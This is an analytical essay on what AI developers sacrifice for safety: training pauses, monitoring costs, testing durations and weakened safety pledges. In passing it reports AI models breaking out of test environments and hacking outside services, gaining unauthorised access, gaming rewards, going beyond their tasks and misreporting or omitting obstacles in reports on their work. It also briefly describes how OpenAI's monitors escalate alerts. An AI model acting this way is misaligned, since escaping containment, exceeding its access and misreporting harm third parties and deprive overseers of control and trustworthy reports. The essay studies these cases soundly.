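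The cost of taking machines off training is the difference in value between what they would have produced and what they produce instead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has usually exceeded capacity. If so, machines freed by a training pause could serve paying customers. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that some of its equipment may turn out to be poorly suited to its needs, and those machines might stand idle.

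Lost market position is the hardest part to estimate. Bloomberg's analysts argue that repeated delays hurt OpenAI more because customers can already buy comparable models elsewhere, according to the Hong Kong news site etnet's *彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026). They also say that a few developers quickly overtake each other, which could reduce the loss because customers who leave may soon come back.

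Anthropic's growth gives a sense of the possible scale. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. If a two-week delay pushed this whole path of growth back by two weeks, revenue would be lower by

$$1 - 1.45^{-2/13} \approx 5.6\%$$

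or about $0.9 billion over the quarter. This is an extreme assumption, because Anthropic also grows by finding new customers for models it already sells.

### What the two companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

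OpenAI described its response in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers steps it took earlier that year. The table draws on these posts and, for its last row, on The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, and an environment is the setting for those tasks.

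| Company and period | What stopped | What went on | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | It discarded three days of a training run | The run, from an earlier point | The model was gaming its rewards |
| Anthropic, April, about a month | Changes to its training environments, apart from repairs | Testing and repair of the environments | Faulty environments were outpacing checks |
| Anthropic, from early April | Most new product features | Security work, with about 150 extra engineers | Growing exposure to attack |
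| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research; customer products | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | The break-in, and evidence about the Astra model |
| Anthropic, summer, several weeks | Higher-risk training environments; outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Lower-risk training | Its models' unauthorised access |
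| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests of its defences | A research model reached the internet |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI kept working on customer products during its two-week pause, so it probably lost few immediate sales, and the main loss would come from delays to later models. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. The longer hold affected the largest run, which was already on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days and may have lasted more than a month.

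OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If these find a likely serious violation, they alert staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

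That is a much smaller share of the company's total. If a tenth of its computing power went to monitored activity, monitoring would add about 2% to the total. But the cost recurs for as long as the monitoring continues. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running monitored models would pay another $200 million a year, slightly more than the cost of the two-week hold in the invented example.

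### Acting before an incident and after one

Anthropic's transfer of engineers is useful evidence because it came before the company had a public incident to answer for. Anthropic's own post dates the effort to early April, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions it alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, so readers could easily mistake it for part of the same response. Each team had to meet strict security criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

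If the 150 engineers each spent ten weeks on security, the work took 60,000 hours, or 150 times what the outside test in the earlier example requires. At an assumed $500,000 a year per engineer, their time cost about $14 million. The features they didn't build in those weeks could have been worth far more than that or very little.

Even a company that cared only about itself would have wanted to do much of this work. It reduced access to customer data and to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a rival could steal. The freeze on changes to training environments is more closely linked to safety. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and let them back only after repairs. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, and in simulations that model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. But the freeze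 also had a commercial purpose, since a model that learns to cheat on tasks is a worse product.

OpenAI also slowed work on its Astra model, which had caused no known harm and had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August it determined that Astra might meet the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first.

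The framework already called for stronger safeguards at that level, so by delaying, OpenAI was partly keeping a public commitment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had also told the White House it planned to delay the release. The break-in was only weeks old, and a second one by a more capable model would have done the company great damage. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the original release date, so outsiders cannot tell how many weeks the company gave up.

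After an incident, a company has even more self-interested reason to stop, because victims may sue, customers may leave, and the same fault may soon cause another break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

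Self-interest could explain some or all of a company's decision to delay a release for testing. Suppose a serious fault discovered after release would cost the company $2 billion in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and two weeks of testing lower the chance of such a fault by five percentage points. Testing then saves the company $100 million on average. If the delay costs $184 million, concern for other people has to account for only the remaining $84 million. If testing lowered the chance by ten points, it would save $200 million on average, and a company with no concern for anyone else would still wait.

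As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The length of a pause may also depend more on how long repairs take than on how long the company is willing to wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing a delay in advance. OpenAI's September pause fits that description. It ended after 11 days, when the company had tested its defences and made the repairs it considered necessary. If the repairs had taken two months, OpenAI might have waited or restarted early, so the 11 days don't measure how long it was willing to wait.

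Some of OpenAI's machines were also in use during the September pause. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as "high-compute red-teaming". The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Other software companies benefited from the Brotli discovery without paying for the pause.

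Anthropic's summer pause is harder to count as a sacrifice for safety, because some of the work it stopped was a safety procedure. The company uses outside cyber tests to learn what an unreleased model can do. Halting them prevented further accidents during testing but also delayed that information. A company that postponed its releases until testing resumed would lose time, while one that released models anyway would expose the public to more risk.

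Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A company has reason to play up its sacrifices when it writes to the public after an accident, and to play them down when it is selling shares. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as a sign that the company won't slow the wider race on its own.

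### The release OpenAI cancelled

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short on staying within its task, getting permission for certain actions and communicating with the user, UA.News reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*.

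This choice is closer to the invented example than a training pause is, because OpenAI had a product and a planned release month. It acted on test results before customers could use the model, although it had just been through a series of incidents with other models. But product quality could explain much of the decision, since few businesses want to pay for an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. Releasing the model could also have been expensive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that dangerous abilities discovered after release could force it to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense".

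The cancellation was partly a delay. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model called Sol. Customers who wanted something better than the existing Astra had to wait for 6.2, and OpenAI lost the extra revenue that 6.1 would have earned in the meantime. It also lost whatever it had spent preparing 6.1 on work it couldn't reuse.

According to OpenAI's safety report on the new models, both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI therefore sometimes releases a model that has gotten worse in some respect. If it published how badly 6.1 and 6.2 did on the same tests, outsiders could start to work out how much misconduct it will tolerate before it gives up a release. They would still have to allow for differences in what the two models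 could earn.

### Counting safety staff

Budgets seem easier to measure than delays, because companies already track staff and computing power. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She calls this a rough estimate.

The share of a company's staff who work on safety depends on who counts as safety staff. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees. One hundred work on safety research, 150 protect its computers, and another 300 engineers spend a tenth of their time on safety tests, equivalent to 30 full-time jobs. The safety share is 2% if only the researchers count and 5.6% if all three groups do. The narrower count would miss most of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic did after their incidents, because much of it was computer security.

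The count also depends on when it is made. An estimate made in March would exclude the 150 engineers whom Anthropic transferred in April, and one made in late summer might exclude most of them because they had returned to product teams. Averaged over a full year, 150 people working on security for ten weeks equal about 29 full-time jobs.

Headcounts also leave out extra hours. An OpenAI employee who works on agent safety wrote that the previous months had been hell for the safety team and that he had missed his sister's wedding (etnet, *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型*, 2026). If a team works 60 hours a week instead of 40, safety work gets 50% more time with the same headcount. Unpaid extra hours reflect what the staff will give up.

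Outside testers also bear some of the cost. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. Testers also complain about sharing limited access to a model. Relaxing those limits would presumably cost a developer far less than a two-week delay, so money alone may not explain them.

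### Counting computing power

A share of computing power is hard to interpret without knowing the total it refers to. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. If a company kept such a pledge by setting aside 20% of its current machines for four years, while its total computing power doubled every six months, those machines would make up 5% of the total after one year and less than 0.1% after four.

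Gan also mentions a much larger proposal, a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The amount would change with the budget each year, so it would grow with the company. It would also cover staff and other expenses, so it can't be compared directly with a share of computing power.

In his calculations, Gan assumes that a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Five percent of that would have been about $450 million, though the total doesn't show how much went to safety.

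Spending would not equal willingness to pay even if everyone agreed on how to count it. Suppose a company gives up 20% of some computing power for monitoring, and its engineers then find a way to do the same monitoring with 5%. Its spending falls by three-quarters, though it values the monitoring as much as before. Another company might spend more only because its monitoring system is inefficient.

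### What the cost of delay depends on in two models

Gan's calculations are part of a pair of papers on slowing AI development. The results come from a mathematical model, and many of its inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than measurements at a company. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output.

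In both papers, a developer divides its computing power $K$ among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability $F$ grows at the rate

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $x$ is the share that goes to capability research and $\phi(F)$ is how productive research is with models of capability $F$. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, as Gan assumes, halving the research share slows progress by about 29%. Total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

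Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay of 12 months. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the whole task takes 17.2. The developer has at most 18 + 12 = 30 months, and

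$$\frac{17.2}{30} \approx 0.57$$

A plan can therefore meet both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes.

The developer in this model loses less by waiting than one might expect, because its computing power keeps growing. After a year it has four times as many machines, so it can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. In one plan, customers receive nothing for the first two years but lose only 13% of the value of five years' services, because most of that value comes later. An executive who needs revenue next year would therefore judge this delay very differently from a regulator who looks five years ahead.

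That plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. It is designed for the case where safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to meet both promises. At the productivity Gan assumes in the main scenario, another plan meets both promises while customers lose only 4.1% of five-year value. Customers' loss under the same two promises therefore varies by a factor of three with the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

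Gan's other paper compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new models, while taking it from research delays every later model and the day when research ends and its machines become available for other uses. If customers can use all of those machines at once, their share of computing power jumps from 45% to 95%. Delaying that jump is a large loss, so the company gives up less by taking computing power from customers. If customers can't use the machines, it gives up less by taking computing power from research. The better choice changes when the customers' share after research ends is 63.5%.

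Replacing the baseline scenario's assumption with an observed figure can overturn this result. The baseline assumes that 55% of computing expenditure goes to uses other than serving paying customers, but one frontier developer's 2026 accounts put that share at 73% or more, according to Gan. At 73%, research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every machine it frees. The comparison is loose because the 73% may include free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research.

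The model also leaves out competitors. Gan uses the 12-month limit in their place, so a company loses no ground by delaying 11 months but is forbidden to delay 13. A real company could lose customers and part of its lead with each week of delay. Gan also doesn't convert a lower risk of catastrophe into money. The papers estimate what customers would lose under different safety plans, but a company's willingness to pay would also depend on how much it values the lower risk.

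## What companies promise and what they do under pressure

In Gan's model, a regulator limits the risk and the delay. So far, AI companies have mostly set such limits themselves, in published policies on when they will test a model, hold it back or stop training. These promises resemble the survey answers discussed earlier because companies make them before they have to give anything up. But breaking a promise can damage a company's reputation, though the company can rewrite the promise before it has to keep it.

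### How to compare a promise with conduct

Suppose the company in the earlier example promises in January to give an outside tester at least two weeks with every new model, but in June releases a model after one week of testing. An observer can ask four questions to work out what this means.

1. Did the company promise something specific? Two weeks of outside testing is easy to check, whereas almost any amount of work could count as "rigorous testing".
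2. Did the situation in the promise arise? A promise to stop training a model that could help build a biological weapon costs nothing until a model comes close to that ability.
3. What did the company choose, and what did it give up? As before, a delay that would have happened anyway doesn't count as a sacrifice.
4. Did the company change the rule first? If it cut the minimum to one week in May, it kept its word in June, but it was no longer willing to promise two weeks.

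An observer who ignores changes to a company's rules can badly misjudge the company. Suppose it makes ten promises, keeps the four that turn out to be easy, and rewrites the other six just before they become hard to keep. It has kept every promise that came due, but observers still don't know whether it would accept an expensive delay.

Audits can also miss a weakened safety framework. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have met the law's requirements for safety frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies. A company that weakened its framework before the audit could still pass if the weaker version met those requirements.

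### Why a company might not do what it promised

A company may do less than it promised for several reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | In the example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | The company was never really willing to wait two weeks | It cuts tests short even when no rival is close and it has learned nothing new |
| New information | The tester can now do the same work in one week | Records from before the decision; longer tests when the news is bad |
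| A different decision-maker | The safety team wrote the promise, but executives chose the release date | The safety team still wanted two weeks |
| A rival's move | A competitor announced a launch for the following Monday | The company waits two weeks when no rival is about to launch |

Only overstatement resembles the hypothetical bias that economists measure in surveys. If the tester has become faster, the company may value the test as much as it did in January. A company that cuts a test short because a rival is about to launch might otherwise have kept its promise. Players in the race experiment similarly tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so.

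When a company loosens a safety commitment, it can be hard to tell whether it learned something new or found the commitment inconvenient. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It had planned to require stronger safeguards automatically once a model could copy itself and operate without human help. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for such safeguards. It replaced the automatic requirement with further testing. It also let six months of improvements to a model build up between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequency.

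Both changes made the policy less demanding. But Anthropic also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. A company that only wanted to save time would have had little reason to do that, so new information is a plausible explanation for the changes. That explanation would be more convincing if the new threshold had immediately required Anthropic to do something expensive.

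### How long OpenAI tested its models

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of the three told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

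OpenAI disagreed. A member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said a week had been enough, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a specific promise. According to the newspaper, the company had told the White House that it would test new models rigorously, a promise that doesn't specify a number of weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published about three months after the launch, contains a more precise rule, under which OpenAI could release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. The rule sets no minimum time for reaching that rating.

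The company's preparations are better evidence of what it would have given up. In April 2024, the preparedness team and OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. So OpenAI was prepared to sacrifice some of the new model's performance but planned to keep the launch date. It also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model was finished. This spending is similar to the outside tester's fee in the invented example, except that OpenAI paid partly to avoid a delay.

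The fallback plan could help only if one week was long enough to find a problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and advises the leaders, also had limited time to analyse them. The difference between the leaders, who chose the date, and the testers, who had to work around it, explains much of this case. But many employees expected GPT-4o to pass. If the leaders did too, they may have thought extra weeks of testing would achieve little, and might have waited longer with a model that worried them.

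OpenAI said it would allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a fall in testing time from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

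If so, some testers had even less time than in the GPT-4o tests that OpenAI had promised to improve on. City AM links the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. But outsiders can't tell how much less testing each model got, because automated tools might do in days what once took months, and teams can do some of the preparation before a model is finished, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

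Frequent releases also make the delays from short tests add up. A company that releases one model a year after six months of testing has a finished model waiting for half the year. If it instead releases a model every six weeks and tests each for two weeks, it has a finished model waiting for a third of the year, even though each test is one-thirteenth as long.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

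The best public figures on testing time for 2026 come from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent a questionnaire to the nine companies in its index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

The institute asked each company for the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had to its most capable model before release. OpenAI (for GPT-5.5) and Google DeepMind (for Gemini 3.1 Pro) both chose "more than two weeks", and the next longer option was more than three weeks. The published answers give no length for Anthropic or Meta, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests.

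| Model or period | Reported time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | Time for safety tests |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Time that staff and outside groups received |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Over two weeks, at most three | Longest access for any one outside evaluator |
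| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Over two weeks, at most three | Longest access for any one outside evaluator |

The newer figures cover only the evaluator who had the longest access, so they don't show that OpenAI at least doubled its testing time after 2025. If one evaluator had 16 days and six others had three days each, "more than two weeks" would be correct, even though the average would be just under five days.

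The lack of an outside test does not always mean that the developer was unwilling to have one, because evaluators can also decide against testing a model. The research organisation METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but decided not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

The questionnaire also asked whether outside tests came before or after many teams inside the company could use the model. Meta said its outside tests finished before broad internal use began, and OpenAI said its tests finished afterward. (The institute's summary states that only OpenAI disclosed this, but Meta's answer is in the appendix.) OpenAI's testers may have started earlier, since the answer covers only when they finished, but OpenAI did not make its staff wait for the complete results. An outside test can't prevent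 harm during internal use if the company gets the results too late, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that models can do harm before release.

OpenAI had little to gain from this answer, because the institute then recommended that it evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. That makes the answer easier to believe than a flattering one. But the institute can't independently verify what companies report, and four companies sent no answers.

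A company's written explanation can be more informative than the option it selects. The institute asked whether companies had released the same version of the model that went through their final safety tests. Google DeepMind selected the option that it had changed the model and described all the changes in its documentation, but explained that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the model card, its public summary of the model, did not mention them. It pointed instead to a fuller report on an earlier model. A reader who saw only the selected option would think the company had disclosed more than it had.

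When asked how far they had implemented their safety frameworks, OpenAI said implementation was in progress and Google DeepMind said it was complete. These answers don't show that Google DeepMind is willing to give up more for safety, because a modest framework is easier to complete than an ambitious one, and the companies may judge their progress by different standards.

A company's general description of its procedures can also differ from what it did for a particular model. Anthropic's process for assessing biological risks includes trials that measure how much an AI model helps people with dangerous tasks. The institute found that Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 less capable than another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may have expected to learn little from a new trial. Time may also have mattered.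 Anthropic (2026) explains in a post about its policy that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was much broader. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Taken literally, this set no limit on how long a delay Anthropic would accept.

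The commitment was always somewhat weaker than that. Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might loosen its requirements if other developers did not keep similar ones. It had also left most of the safeguards for its most dangerous future models undefined, so outsiders could not have checked whether it had put them in place.

In Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

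| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its safeguards at least match theirs |
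| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the case of a close competitor with weak safeguards, but the cases it does list imply that it makes no commitment in that one. It uses the same case to explain its new policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In February it said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

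When Anthropic is ahead, the size of its lead now limits how long it promises to wait. If it were nine months ahead and considered a lead of less than three months insignificant, it would be committed to at most six months of delay. When competitors are close, a single careless company can release Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of being able to show that it had contained the risk, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could.

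In its post, Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US political climate had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

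This account includes both new information and rivals' behaviour, along with signs of overstatement. Anthropic recalls that even in 2023 it expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed the safeguards. When it became clear that they might not, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and risked a very long pause. Instead, it changed the pledge before reaching the higher levels, so it neither kept nor broke the most demanding part.

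Anthropic did keep a less expensive part of its policy. In May 2025 it introduced the stronger safeguards that the policy required against chemical and biological weapons, and it says the costs to the company were reasonable. It later withdrew an open-ended commitment. These two decisions don't show where its limit lies between a cost it considers reasonable and an open-ended one.

One of the seven outside experts on the index's review panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel worried that if strict rules apply only when competitors have similar ones, companies will race to the bottom. Anthropic's example may matter more than most because it published the first such framework, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, by GovAI's count.

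Much of this disagreement depends on whether competitors would follow if one company paused. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if nobody pauses, 12% if Anthropic pauses alone and 4% if the others join it. If $p$ is the chance that they join, pausing reduces the risk when

$$12(1 - p) + 4p < 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 0.25$$

With these invented figures, Anthropic's argument holds if the chance that competitors would join a pause is below 25%, and an unconditional pause is safer if the chance is higher. The 11 frameworks are weak evidence that competitors would join, because a company gives up far less by publishing a policy than by stopping work.

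The new policy is more demanding in other ways. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. These rules make it easier to learn why Anthropic refused a delay, but they don't require it to accept one.

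Anyone checking Anthropic's conduct also has to use the version of the policy in force at the time, because a release in March 2026 and one in July could pose the same risk but fall under different rules. Anthropic lists updates on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, and the May update revised a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

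### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI changed its rules almost a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge. According to reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". If a rival releases a dangerous model without strong safeguards, OpenAI could therefore lower its requirements without breaking its policy. It would appear to have kept its promise, even though the rival's release had changed what it was willing to do.

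A company can also narrow what its policy covers. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The institute later found no mention of manipulation tests in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, whereas Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation. If OpenAI ran no such tests, that was consistent with its revised framework, and only a comparison with the older version would show that the policy had narrowed.

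The institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Anyone can confirm this for Anthropic by comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0, but the finding for the other three companies depends more on how the reviewers read their policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are seriously concerned about advanced AI. The reviewers may have expected more of the companies than other experts would. Even so, they gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, the highest grade in that category.

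Conditional promises can leave every company waiting for the others. Suppose two companies would each accept a three-month pause if the other did the same. They can pause together if each can verify what the other is doing. If neither can, both may carry on, and an observer would wrongly conclude that neither was willing to pause. The index describes the leading developers' calls for a slowdown as conditional on companies in several countries stopping at the same time, with none committed to going first.

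The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the delays of that summer. A company with a weaker written promise can still choose to wait, especially after an accident. But others can't plan around a delay nobody has promised, and a competitor deciding whether to pause needs to know beforehand what the other companies will do.

### What AI startups gave up for their principles

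James Bessen and colleagues surveyed a larger group of companies, all of them AI startups, and found that 58% had ethical principles for AI. Of those with principles, 28% had dropped training data and 9% had turned down business. Dropping data can make a product worse, and turning down business reduces revenue, so these startups report having given something up.

Between 28% and 37% of the startups with principles dropped data or turned down business, depending on how many did both. The other 63% to 72% did neither, but the survey figures don't show that most of the startups ignored their principles when following them became expensive.

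Many of these startups may never have faced a choice between their principles and a dataset or a customer. Suppose only 35% had ever had data that their principles told them not to use. If the 28% that dropped data all belonged to this group, then 80% of the startups that faced the choice dropped the data. A startup may also have collected only data that fit its principles from the beginning, and so had nothing to drop. Another may have made a different sacrifice, such as spending months removing personal details from its data. And some principles are so general that no dataset would violate them.

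The 28% could also overstate what startups gave up for ethical reasons. A startup might have dropped data because it was inaccurate or because a lawyer advised it to, and then called the decision ethical. Startups also differ from frontier developers, which have far more money but face greater pressure to release models quickly.

Frontier developers sometimes turn down business over a principle. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had earlier banned military uses and then relaxed the ban, so the rule it lost the contract over was narrower than its original one. Researchers who asked only whether it had turned down business would learn about the lost contract but not the relaxed ban. To measure both, they would have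 to ask each company which of its principles had conflicted with a dataset, a customer or a deadline, what it did each time, and whether it had changed the principle beforehand.
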